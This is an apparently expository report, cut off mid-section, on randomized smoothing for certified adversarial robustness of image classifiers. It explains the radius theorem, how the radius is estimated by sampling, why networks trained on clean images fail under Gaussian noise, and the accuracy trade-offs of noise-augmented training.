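# Why randomized smoothing needs noise-augmented training, and what that training costs for large pretrained models

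## What does randomized smoothing guarantee, and what does it need from the classifier?

Randomized smoothing turns an image classifier into one whose predictions provably stay the same when the input changes slightly. It makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the original classifier on every copy, and returns the most common class. It works with any classifier, including a large neural network that nobody knows how to analyse. But the guarantee is of little use if the classifier cannot recognise noisy images, so most users train the classifier on noisy images first. For a large pretrained model, that extra training is expensive.

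### Adversarial perturbations and certified defences

A neural network that labels photographs accurately will often mislabel one that an attacker has altered imperceptibly. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification of Machine Learning Models*, define an adversarial example as an input that is a small distance from an ordinary input but receives a different label. They illustrate this with a picture of a panda that a network labels a gibbon after faint noise is added.

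To measure distance in this definition, the version of randomized smoothing that this report covers uses the l2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, a perturbation of l2 norm 1.0 can change one pixel value across its whole range, which is 255 steps in an ordinary image file, or 1,000 pixel values by 8 steps each. A guarantee in this norm does not extend to changes such as rotating the picture, which looks harmless but changes many pixel values at once.

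Most defences are empirical, which means the evidence for them is that the attacks tried so far have failed. The best known is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and adds them to the training set with their correct labels. Evidence of this kind has often proved unreliable. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, reports that one team circumvented 13 published defences with attacks designed for each, and that another pair of researchers bypassed ten detection methods. For a given image, a certified defence provides a radius and a proof that no perturbation smaller than that radius can change the prediction.

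Early certified defences analysed the inside of the network, which limited them to small networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that the exact methods had not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations, and that none of these defences had worked on ImageNet, the standard collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

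*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) introduced PixelDP, which uses differential privacy to certify a classifier's predictions. Differential privacy adds enough randomness to statistics computed from a database that changing one record barely changes the distribution of the results. PixelDP treats the image as the database and its pixels as the records. If the classifier's computation includes the right amount of noise, a small change to the image can shift the classifier's average output only slightly, so the top class stays the same if its lead is large enough. With Google's Inception network on ImageNet, PixelDP certified correct labels for 60% of test images against perturbations of l2 norm up to 0.1, but ordinary accuracy fell by 8.5 percentage points.

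Cohen and colleagues named the operation randomized smoothing. They kept the noise but replaced the privacy theory with a direct analysis of Gaussian distributions, which gave much larger radii for the same classifier. For example, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the classifier returns one class on 80% of noisy copies of an input and another on the remaining 20%. The inequalities behind PixelDP then give a radius of about 0.12, while Cohen and colleagues' formula gives 0.42.

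### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Call the ordinary model f the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns, for an image x, the class that f is most likely to return when Gaussian noise is added to x:

g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, and it is the same for every image. Two probabilities determine the guarantee. The top-class probability p_A is the probability that f returns its most frequent class on a noisy copy of x, and p_B is the corresponding probability for the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same class for every perturbed image x + δ as long as the l2 norm of δ is below

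R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here R is the certified radius, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, 0.5 becomes 0, 0.8 becomes 0.84 and 0.99 becomes 2.33.

In practice almost everyone uses a simpler form. The runner-up can never have more than 1 − p_A, and putting that value in for p_B gives

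R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Replacing p_B with 1 − p_A can lose a certificate that the full formula would give. If f returned the top class on 40% of noisy copies and no other class on more than 10%, the full formula at σ = 0.5 would give a radius of 0.26, while the simplified one would give no certificate because it requires p_A above one half. Cohen and colleagues found such cases unusual. When their base classifiers missed the top class, they mostly predicted the same other class, so 1 − p_A was a fair estimate of p_B.

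The radius depends steeply on the classifier's p_A. At σ = 0.5, a p_A of 0.99 gives a radius of about 1.16, a p_A of 0.8 gives 0.42, and a p_A of 0.55 gives 0.06. The radius is zero when p_A is 0.5, and below that the short formula gives no certificate.

p_A must be the share of all the noisy copies, including any on which the classifier is unsure. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that if a system discards nine copies in ten because the classifier is unsure of them, a 90% majority among the rest may be only 9% of the noise distribution, and the proof uses the 9%. In one of their counterexamples, applying the formula to the remaining copies gives a radius of 0.19 around a point that is only 0.1 from a change of label.

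### Why the radius holds

The proof for two classes is short, and it shows why the formula doesn't depend on the internals of f. For an image x and a perturbation δ, the noisy copies of x form a Gaussian cloud around x, and the noisy copies of x + δ form the same cloud shifted by δ. The proof assumes only that f returns class A on a share p_A of the original cloud. We need to determine whether f must then return A on more than half of the shifted cloud.

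Since f could be any function, the proof looks for the worst. A maximally unhelpful f would return A on exactly the share p_A of the original cloud, and would place those points where the shifted cloud is thinnest. The density of the shifted cloud relative to the original depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it rises steadily in that direction. The worst f therefore returns A on everything behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and the other class on everything beyond it. In other words, the worst case is a linear classifier. (The argument is essentially the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to find the most powerful test between two hypotheses.)

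For A to hold a share p_A of the original cloud, the boundary has to sit at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Moving the centre of the cloud towards it by the length of δ leaves A with the share

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

and this is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.8, a perturbation of 0.3 leaves A with at least 60% of the noisy copies even in the worst case. At 0.42 the worst-case share is down to one half, and at 0.5 it is 44%, so that an unlucky choice of f would flip the label.

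No proof could give a larger radius without more information about f, because for any perturbation longer than R, the linear classifier just described fits the known probabilities and changes its answer. A real network is not that linear classifier, so R is a lower bound on the distance to the smoothed network's nearest adversarial example, and the true distance may be much greater. Cohen and colleagues construct an artificial case in which g never changes its answer, yet the formula certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero.

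### Estimating the radius by sampling

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certificate uses an estimate. For each image, Cohen and colleagues use the following procedure, which later work has largely kept.

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class as a guess at the top class.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often that class comes up.
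3. Compute from the count a lower bound on p_A that is wrong with probability at most 0.1%. The standard tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval, a confidence interval for a proportion.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The procedure uses separate samples to choose the class and to estimate its probability, because reusing the copies that picked the winner would bias the estimate upward. If step 1 picks the wrong class, the procedure will nearly always abstain in step 4, because a class that is not the top one cannot have a probability above one half. When the votes are decisive, using a lower bound reduces the radius only slightly. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the bound is about 0.989, and at σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.15, compared with 1.16 for a true probability of 0.99.

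A user who needs only the prediction of g, without a certified radius, can use far fewer noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues use a separate test for this, which abstains when the counts for the top two classes are too close to determine the winner. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit the abstention, because a perturbation just inside the certified radius may make the two classes almost equally likely. The prediction of g stays the same, but sampling may no longer be able to determine it.

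Sampling also limits the radius. A classifier that returns the right class on every noisy copy has a p_A of 1 and an infinite true radius, but 100,000 unanimous votes do not prove that p_A is 1. If the true value were p, the chance of a unanimous result would be p^100,000, which stays above 0.1% as long as p is above 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. This is the best lower bound the procedure can return. Its Φ⁻¹ is 3.81, so with 100,000 samples no image can receive a radius above about 3.8σ, which is 1.9 at σ = 0.5. More samples raise this limit very slowly. A radius of 4σ requires about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ requires about 24 million.

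*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) traces the problem to the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is more cautious than its stated error rate requires, especially when p_A is close to 1. A randomized version of the interval has exactly the stated error rate and gives larger radii, with the largest gains near the ceiling.

The theorem assumes exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2022) describes simple ways to build a model that the standard procedure certifies as robust at chosen points, even though there are adversarial examples nearby. The theorem still holds, because the flaw is in implementations. The paper also gives a corrected procedure that adds negligible overhead for images.

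### What is left for the classifier to do

A certificate guarantees that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A base classifier that returned "dog" for every input would get the maximum radius on every image but be useless. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at radius r, which is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier g labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. At r = 0, this is the smoothed accuracy, the share of images that g labels correctly.

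Cohen and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, show how the measure behaves. They trained a separate 110-layer network as the base classifier for each noise level, using images with that amount of noise.

| Noise level σ | Smoothed accuracy (r = 0) | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
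| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

The zeros in the upper rows come from the sampling ceiling of 3.8σ, which is 0.46 at the lowest noise level and 0.95 at the next. The radius is proportional to σ, so more noise should allow larger radii, but it also makes the images harder to recognise, and smoothed accuracy in the first column falls from 83% to 47% down the table. Low noise therefore gives the highest certified accuracy at small radii, but only high noise can certify any images at large radii.

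The radius formula implies that, to certify a radius r, the base classifier f must classify at least a fraction Φ(r/σ) of the noisy copies correctly. At σ = 0.5 that means 84% for a radius of 0.5, 97.7% for a radius of 1.0 and 99.9% for a radius of 1.5, before any allowance for sampling error. This requirement concerns only random noise, not an adversary. Cohen and colleagues present this as the main attraction of the method, because it reduces adversarial robustness, an unsolved problem, to "the comparably solved domain of supervised learning". Anyone can measure accuracy under random noise by adding noise to test images, and can improve it with ordinary training methods.

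The guarantee holds for any base classifier, but it does not make that classifier accurate. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) stresses that useful radii depend on how stable the classifier is under noise. Lecuyer and colleagues saw this in early work on the method. Their proof required noise only at prediction time, but when they left it out of training, certified accuracy was close to zero.

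## Why does a classifier trained on clean images fail under Gaussian noise?

Ordinary training fits a network to clean photographs. Gaussian noise at the levels used in smoothing moves a photograph far outside the region that clean photographs occupy, where ordinary training doesn't determine the network's output. In practice the network's answers there are mostly wrong, and judging by the published numbers, it often seems to give the same wrong answer for many different images.

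### How far the noise moves an image

Smoothing makes a noisy copy of an image by adding an independent random number to every pixel value. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the usual input for ImageNet networks, has three values per pixel, or d = 150,528 in total. The squared length of the noise is the sum of d squared random numbers, each equal to σ² on average. With so many terms, the high and low ones nearly cancel, so the length is almost always very close to σ√d. At σ = 0.5, σ√d is 194, and more than 99% of noisy copies lie at a distance between 193 and 195 from the original.

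The standard procedure can certify a radius of at most 1.9 at that noise level, so the noise is about 100 times longer than the largest perturbation it protects against. It is so much longer because it spreads over every direction at once. Along any single direction, including the attacker's, its standard deviation is only 0.5, and the radius formula depends only on the component in the attacker's direction. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random changes "drown out" the small adversarial one. The noise has to be strong enough in every direction because nobody knows the attacker's direction in advance.

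How much the noise disturbs a classifier depends on its size relative to the variation in the image. *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) lists the standard deviation of ImageNet pixel values as 0.229 for red, 0.224 for green and 0.225 for blue. Noise at σ = 0.5 therefore has more than twice the standard deviation of the pixel values and about five times the power (the square of the standard deviation). Most networks first subtract the average pixel value and divide by the standard deviation, so their inputs have a spread of about 1 during training. The same step gives noisy images a much wider spread, as the last column shows.

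| Noise level σ | Length of the noise (224 × 224 colour image) | Largest certifiable radius (100,000 copies) | Noise relative to pixel variation | Spread of the network's input (clean = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 47 | 0.46 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 0.95 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.50 | 194 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 1.00 | 388 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 4.6 |

A few lines of code could distinguish a noisy image from a clean one. Pixel values in a photograph run from 0 to 1, but noise at σ = 0.5 pushes at least 31% of them outside that range, and smoothing does not clip them. The same noise makes neighbouring pixels, which usually have similar values in a photograph, typically differ by about 0.7.

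Cohen and colleagues conclude that, once the noise level σ is moderately high, natural images and their noisy versions have "virtually disjoint support", meaning almost no image could plausibly belong to both groups. Two networks could therefore agree on every clean image and disagree on every noisy one, and clean training data would provide no basis for choosing between them. A network trained only on clean images may thus fail on noisy ones, though not necessarily, because what it learned could in principle carry over.

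The noise also does not destroy the picture's content. Based on Gao and colleagues' figures, two unrelated ImageNet photographs are roughly 124 apart, so a noisy copy at σ = 0.5 is further from its original than an unrelated photograph is. But the copy is even further from the unrelated photograph, at about 230, because random noise is almost at right angles to the line between the two clean photographs. A program that had both clean photographs could therefore match the noisy copy to the right one practically every time.

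Higher resolution helps for a similar reason. Cohen and colleagues point out that a 224 × 224 image stays recognisable under noise that makes a 56 × 56 version unrecognisable. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of the larger image cuts the noise's standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.125 and preserves the large shapes.

Networks trained on noisy images show that enough information survives the noise to classify many images correctly. Trained this way, Cohen and colleagues' ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, reaches a smoothed accuracy of 57% on ImageNet at σ = 0.5. The same architecture with ordinary training reaches about 76% on clean images. So for this architecture, at most about 19 points of any accuracy loss at this noise level are unavoidable, and the rest come from the mismatch between the training images and the noisy ones.

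### What happens when the network is smoothed as it stands

Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) measured the mismatch directly in *Denoised Smoothing*, as a baseline for a method that cleans each noisy copy before classifying it. They smoothed PyTorch's standard ResNet-50, without changing its weights, using 10,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet image. They compared it with Cohen and colleagues' ResNet-50, which had been trained on noisy images.

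| Radius | Clean training: smoothed accuracy | Clean training: certified accuracy | Noise training: smoothed accuracy | Noise training: certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 49% | 32% | 70% | 62% |
| 0.50 | 12% | 4% | 70% | 52% |
| 0.75 | 12% | 2% | 62% | 45% |
| 1.00 | 0% | 0% | 62% | 39% |
| 1.25 | 0% | 0% | 62% | 34% |
| 1.50 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 29% |

(Cohen and colleagues' own figure for the noise-trained network at radius 0.5 is 49%, slightly below the 52% here.)

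Smoothed accuracy differs between rows because the rows use different noise levels. The table does not state these levels, but the number of noisy copies sampled sets a minimum for them. With 10,000 copies, the largest certifiable radius is about 3.2σ, so a radius of 0.5 needs a σ of at least 0.16, and a radius of 1.0 needs at least 0.31. If Salman and colleagues used the same four levels as Cohen and colleagues, the 49% belongs to σ = 0.12, the 12% to σ = 0.25, and the zeros to 0.5 or above.

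On that reading, accuracy falls gradually as the noise increases. When the noise varies half as much as the picture, the unchanged network still labels about half the images correctly. At σ = 0.12, certifying a radius of 0.25 requires the right answer on about 98% of noisy copies, and the network meets that requirement for 32% of images. Smoothed accuracy falls to 12% when the noise varies slightly more than the picture, and to zero when it varies twice as much as the picture.

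Lowering the noise level doesn't solve the problem, because the certified radius shrinks in proportion. Gao and colleagues compared pairs of networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and ImageNet. The networks in each pair had the same architecture, but only one had trained on noisy images. They smoothed both at increasing noise levels and attacked them with a method designed for smoothed classifiers. With no noise, the two were equally accurate. As the noise increased, the clean-trained network's accuracy collapsed sooner. Its accuracy on ordinary images was already falling at the noise levels where smoothing began to give useful protection against the attack.

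CIFAR-10 images have only 32 × 32 pixels, so there are far fewer values over which to average out the noise. On these images, Salman and colleagues' unchanged 110-layer network had a smoothed accuracy between 9% and 16% at every noise level they report. Guessing among the ten classes would give 10%, and noise-trained networks scored between 45% and 77%.

In the most recent comparison, Lin and colleagues smoothed a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, with the noise level fixed at σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples per image. The ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of 16 × 16-pixel patches.

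| Radius | CIFAR-10, clean training | CIFAR-10, noise training | ImageNet, clean training | ImageNet, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.4% | 63.4% | 0.4% | 56.5% |
| 0.25 | 4.8% | 51.8% | 0.4% | 52.7% |
| 0.50 | 0.8% | 41.4% | 0.2% | 45.4% |
| 1.00 | 0.0% | 21.8% | 0.0% | 34.6% |

Better certification procedures did not rescue the clean-trained networks. Lin and colleagues also ran five other published variants of smoothing without noise training, including Voráček's method, which gets tighter bounds from the same samples. None of the five exceeded a smoothed accuracy of 13% on CIFAR-10 or 4.2% on ImageNet. With noise training, the same five reached between 61% and 83% on CIFAR-10 and between 54% and 65% on ImageNet. This is what the theory predicts, since a tighter bound on p_A cannot help when the true p_A belongs to the wrong class. (Lin and colleagues' own method is the exception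 in their table. It replaces all the noisy passes with an approximation calculated from a single run on the clean image.)

Clean training also fails under other kinds of noise. Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison for guarantees in the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes in pixel values, where smoothing uses Laplace or uniform noise. With clean training, the earlier methods' certified accuracy stayed below 15% on CIFAR-10 and below 7% on ImageNet at every radius. The best of them reached 69.8% on CIFAR-10 and 53.6% on ImageNet with noise training, at the smallest radius tested.

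### Certificates for the wrong class

A network trained on clean images could fail on noisy ones in two ways. It could return a different class for each noisy copy of an image, or it could settle on one wrong class. If the answers were scattered, no class would win more than half the votes and the procedure would abstain, so the user would know that something was wrong. If one wrong class wins nearly every vote, the procedure returns that class with a large certified radius.

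Lin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results suggest the second kind of failure for at least some images. Smoothed accuracy was 8.4%, so the network returned the right class for most noisy copies of those images. If it had guessed at random on each copy, p_A would have been about 10%, the procedure would have abstained on every image, and smoothed accuracy would have been zero. At σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.25 requires the right class on at least 69% of noisy copies, and 4.8% of images met that threshold. A network that returned "frog" for almost every noisy image would produce similar results, since a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images are frogs.

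Results with uniform noise suggest even more clearly that a classifier trained without noise can return the same class for every noisy image. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, the uniform-noise method without noise training certified between 9% and 11% of CIFAR-10 images at every radius from 0.5 to 3.0. Certified accuracy normally falls steeply as the radius grows, but it stays near 10% if the classifier returns one class for everything, because its answers never change and are correct for one image in ten. The evidence is indirect, because the table does not list which classes the networks returned, but scattered guessing would not produce these figures.

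The theorem allows such certificates because it guarantees only that the smoothed classifier's answer is stable, not that it matches the true label or even the base classifier f's answer on the clean image. Suppose f labels a clean photograph "cat" but labels 99% of its noisy copies "frog" at σ = 0.5. The smoothed classifier then returns "frog" with a certified radius of about 1.16. The certificate is valid because no perturbation shorter than that can change the answer. The noise is centred on the clean photograph, but practically none of the noisy copies fall near it, so f's correct answer there has no effect on the vote.

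A user who smoothed an off-the-shelf network and checked only the average radius or the abstention rate could conclude that the defence worked well. They would find the problem only by testing on labelled images.

### What goes wrong inside the network

Gaussian noise has the same power at every level of detail, whereas a photograph has most of its power in large shapes and gradual changes of brightness. The finest detail in a noisy photograph is therefore almost entirely noise. Networks that average over many pixels in their early layers remove much of this noise, but networks that pass fine detail to later layers do not. Ordinary training does not penalise a network for relying on fine detail, because it often helps classify clean photographs.

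To find which design choices affect accuracy under noise, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, ranked 1,174 pretrained models by ImageNet accuracy with and without Gaussian noise added to the images. They also compared models that differed in only one respect. The models that gained places under noise tended to have larger filters or patches in the first layer, lower input resolution, and average pooling instead of max pooling. The paper also proves results that explain these patterns.

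For the first layer, the proof covers filters that blur the image rather than sharpen it. The noise power that gets through such a filter falls with the square of its width, so going from 16 × 16 to 32 × 32 pixel patches cuts it to a quarter. Intuitively, a filter twice as wide averages four times as many independent random numbers. Similarly, shrinking a noisy image from 384 × 384 to 224 × 224 pixels leaves about a third of the noise power per pixel. Randomized smoothing adds noise to whatever image the base classifier receives, so a defender would benefit from this only by making the shrinking step part of the base classifier.

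The evidence that larger patches help is weaker than the change in ranks suggests, because a model that starts near the bottom of the ranking can gain many places while losing as much accuracy as its rivals. Among base-size transformers trained only on the standard ImageNet collection, the one with 32-pixel patches climbed 506 places and the one with 16-pixel patches climbed 375, but they lost nearly the same accuracy, 16.5 and 16.9 points. When the same two designs were first trained on a larger image collection, the one with 32-pixel patches lost more, 15.4 points against 13.3. The effect of resolution is more consistent. Models with 384-pixel inputs lost more accuracy than their 224-pixel counterparts in every pair that Kim and colleagues list.

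Controlled experiments give better support for the filter result. Kim and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 with different first-layer filter sizes and input resolutions on five smaller datasets of pets, everyday objects, aircraft, birds and cars. The versions with larger filters and lower resolution were more accurate on test images with added noise.

A similar experiment changed pooling, the step in which a network replaces a small window of values with a single number. The original ResNet-50 takes the maximum of the window. If all the values in a window would be equal without noise, the average of the noisy values is correct on average and varies less than any single value. The maximum is systematically too high because it picks whichever value the noise raised most. For a window of nine values, the excess averages about 1.5 times the standard deviation of the noise. Max pooling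 therefore passes inflated values to later layers across the whole image. Replacing it with average pooling raised accuracy on noisy test images from 27.3% to 43.1% for aircraft and from 42.2% to 51.2% for cars, but only from 26.1% to 26.8% for birds.

The constants networks use to rescale their input also differ between model families. CLIP, OpenAI's family of models trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, divides pixel values by about 0.26, whereas many vision transformers trained on labelled images divide by 0.5. The same noise is therefore up to 1.91 times as large when it reaches CLIP's first layer. Kim and colleagues found that CLIP transformers cope worse with noise than transformers trained on labels, and attribute most of the difference to these constants. Their proof gives an upper limit on how strongly the output can react to a change in the input. Smaller first-layer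 weights could offset the constants, so the proof alone does not establish how much of the measured gap the constants cause.

Batch normalisation probably makes the failure worse in ResNets, because it rescales the network's internal signals using averages stored during training, and averages from clean images do not fit the wider spread of noisy ones. This cannot be the whole explanation, because vision transformers normalise each image separately, and Lin and colleagues' ViT-B/16 still fell to 0.4%.

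### Does a larger model cope better?

Under moderate noise, larger models lose less accuracy. Kim and colleagues' results for four vision transformers, with about 6 million to about 300 million weights, give the clearest comparison. All four used 16-pixel patches, 224-pixel images, the same training recipe and the same pretraining data.

| Model size | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on noisy images | Points lost |
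|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 75.5% | 40.3% | 35.1 |
| Small | 81.4% | 62.4% | 19.0 |
| Base | 84.5% | 71.2% | 13.3 |
| Large | 85.8% | 76.6% | 9.2 |

Kim and colleagues, who compared changes in rank, considered model size less important than patch size and resolution. But model size affects accuracy much more than either. The figures are the base classifier's accuracies on noisy images, without a majority vote, and they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting smoothed accuracy at a particular σ.

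The training recipe matters too. With the same patches, resolution and pretraining data, the base-size model lost 20.9 points under the original recipe, 13.3 under a later one with more data augmentation and regularisation, and 10.6 under a revised version of the later recipe. The better recipe brought the base model almost level with the large model trained under the older recipe. Part of the apparent advantage of recent large models may therefore come from their training recipes.

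ResNets show the same trend at a smaller scale. *Black-box Smoothing* (2020), an earlier version of Salman and colleagues' paper, includes baselines for three standard ImageNet ResNets smoothed without modifying them. Certified accuracy at radius 0.25 was 18% for ResNet-18, 26% for ResNet-34 and 32% for ResNet-50.

Models trained on very large collections without class labels are also vulnerable. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested four CLIP models and two models from DINOv2, a family that Meta trained on 142 million unlabelled images. These models turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that a simpler classifier can use. Liu and colleagues applied nine kinds of ordinary image change, including Gaussian noise, at strengths typical of everyday editing, and measured how far the embedding moved. They judged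 all six models generally non-robust, and found that classification accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the movement. In pairs with the same training method and similar size, the vision transformer's embedding always moved less than the ResNet's.

None of these studies reports the smoothed accuracy of a large pretrained model on raw noise at σ = 0.5. The nearest measurement is for Lin and colleagues' ViT-B/16, which has about 86 million weights and scored 0.4%. Scale therefore seems to raise the noise level at which accuracy collapses, but by how much is uncertain for the largest models. A large certified radius also requires more than good average accuracy on noisy images, because the classifier has to assign the right class to nearly all noisy copies of the individual image.

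Indirect evidence from DINOv2 suggests that making a model larger does not remove the trade-off at high noise. *Beyond Classification* (2025) compared the small, base and large versions on images that had been strongly noised and then denoised. The larger versions were more accurate on clean images, but accuracy fell significantly for all three, by about the same proportion.

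## How does training on noisy images fix the failure?

Noise-augmented training gives the network labelled examples of the noisy images it must classify after smoothing. Lecuyer and colleagues trained this way, and Cohen and colleagues kept the procedure and explained why it suits a majority vote. This training works well at low noise levels and less well at high ones. Later researchers have mostly changed the training loss to get larger certified radii from the same architectures.

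### The recipe

Training on noisy images adds one step to an ordinary training loop. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, each weight update works as follows.

1. Take a batch of training images and apply the usual random crops and flips.
2. For each image, draw new Gaussian noise at the level σ that smoothing will use, and add it to the pixel values.
3. Normalise the noisy image with the network's usual constants.
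4. Run the network and compute the cross-entropy loss against the image's original label.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the average loss over the batch.

The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The softmax function produces the probabilities by turning the network's raw class scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

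The noise in step 2 has to be new each time because a network could memorise a fixed noisy copy. The ImageNet recipe passes through the training set 90 times, so the network receives each photograph with 90 different noise patterns. Certification then uses 100,000 patterns per test image, all of them new to the network.

Adding the noise before normalising keeps σ, and therefore the certified radius, in the units of the original image. On ImageNet, normalisation divides pixel values by about 0.225. Noise of 0.5 added afterwards would be only about 0.11 on the original scale, and the radius would shrink by the same factor. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by making normalisation the first layer of the network.

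### Why the ordinary loss suits a majority vote

Nothing in the recipe mentions votes or radii. Cohen and colleagues justify it by starting from what the smoothed classifier needs, which is a high probability that f labels a noisy copy correctly. For training images x₁, x₂, … with labels c₁, c₂, …, a natural aim is to maximise the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

Σ log P(f(xᵢ + ε) = cᵢ).

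Gradient-based training cannot pursue this aim directly. On any one noisy copy, f is either right or wrong, and a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the decision as it was, so there is no slope to follow. Cohen and colleagues therefore replace the right-or-wrong decision with the softmax probability of the correct class, written s, which changes smoothly with the weights. The aim becomes

Σ log E[s(xᵢ + ε)],

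where E is the average over the noise.

The average is now inside the logarithm, so estimating it well would take many noisy copies of each image at every step. Jensen's inequality offers a way round this. Because the logarithm is a concave function, the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms:

log E[s(x + ε)] ≥ E[log s(x + ε)].

The right-hand side is the negative of the ordinary cross-entropy loss on noisy images, and a single noisy copy gives an unbiased estimate of it. Reducing that loss therefore raises a lower bound on the softmax version of the aim.

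The bound is exact when the network gives the correct class the same probability on every noisy copy, and it loosens as that probability varies more between copies. Suppose the probability is 0.9 on nine copies in ten and 0.001 on the tenth. The average probability is 0.81, and minus its logarithm is 0.21, but the average cross-entropy loss is 0.79. Nearly nine tenths of that loss comes from the one bad copy. Training then concentrates on the few noise patterns where the network does worst, even though the majority vote is already correct by a wide margin.

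The softmax step introduces a separate error, which can go in either direction. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.456 on every copy also has a loss of 0.79. This network is right on every copy, so p_A is 1, if the remaining probability is spread thinly over many classes, but it is wrong on every copy if one other class has all of it.

These gaps close when the loss is small. If a network mislabels a noisy copy, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that copy is at least 0.69. The share of mislabelled copies therefore cannot exceed the average loss divided by 0.69, and an average loss of 0.07 on an image guarantees a p_A of at least about 0.9. The bound is weakest for images whose loss stays high, which are common at high noise.

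### Accuracy by noise level

Cohen and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 on ImageNet for each of three noise levels. They certified 500 test images with each one.

| Noise level σ | Smoothed accuracy (r = 0) | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

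Noise-augmented training fixes most of the failure, but smoothed accuracy is still lower than the same architecture's accuracy on clean images, by 9 points at the lowest noise level and 32 points at the highest.

The column for radius 1.0 shows the trade-off. To certify an image at that radius, the σ = 0.5 network must label about 97.7% of the image's noisy copies correctly. Of every 100 images, it classifies 57 correctly and certifies 37 of those at this radius. The σ = 1.0 network needs to label only 84% of the copies correctly, but it classifies only 44 images correctly and certifies 33. It certifies slightly fewer images at this radius because its loss in accuracy outweighs the easier requirement. Beyond radius 1.9, only the noisiest network can certify anything. Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks follow the same pattern.

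Users normally train a separate network for each σ because the best features depend on the noise level. Fine detail that helps at σ = 0.25 is lost at σ = 1.0. Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy fell when the training noise differed from the smoothing noise. Users therefore have to decide which radii matter before training.

The benefit of higher resolution is also visible in these results. At σ = 1.0, the ImageNet network classifies 44% of images correctly among 1,000 classes, almost as often as the CIFAR-10 network does among ten. Cohen and colleagues also proved that a smoothed classifier can be converted into one for images twice as wide and high, with the same predictions and twice the σ and certified radius. The larger radius partly reflects the change in scale, because the same visible change has twice the l2 norm in the larger image.

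Noise-augmented training also lets the network use its full capacity, unlike earlier certified defences. The strongest earlier method that Cohen and colleagues tested forces many of a network's filters to zero so that it can prove robustness. On CIFAR-10, with the same small residual network, smoothing with noise-augmented training certified more images than this method at all but the smallest radii.

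### Changing the loss to enlarge the radius

Cohen and colleagues suspected that a better training scheme existed, perhaps one that maximised certified accuracy at a chosen radius. Their own objective is poorly matched to the radius. At σ = 0.5, raising p_A from 0.5 to 0.6 increases its logarithm by 0.18 and the radius by 0.13, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the logarithm by only 0.009 but the radius by 0.38. Ordinary noise training therefore gives little reward for removing the last few errors, even though large radii depend on removing them.

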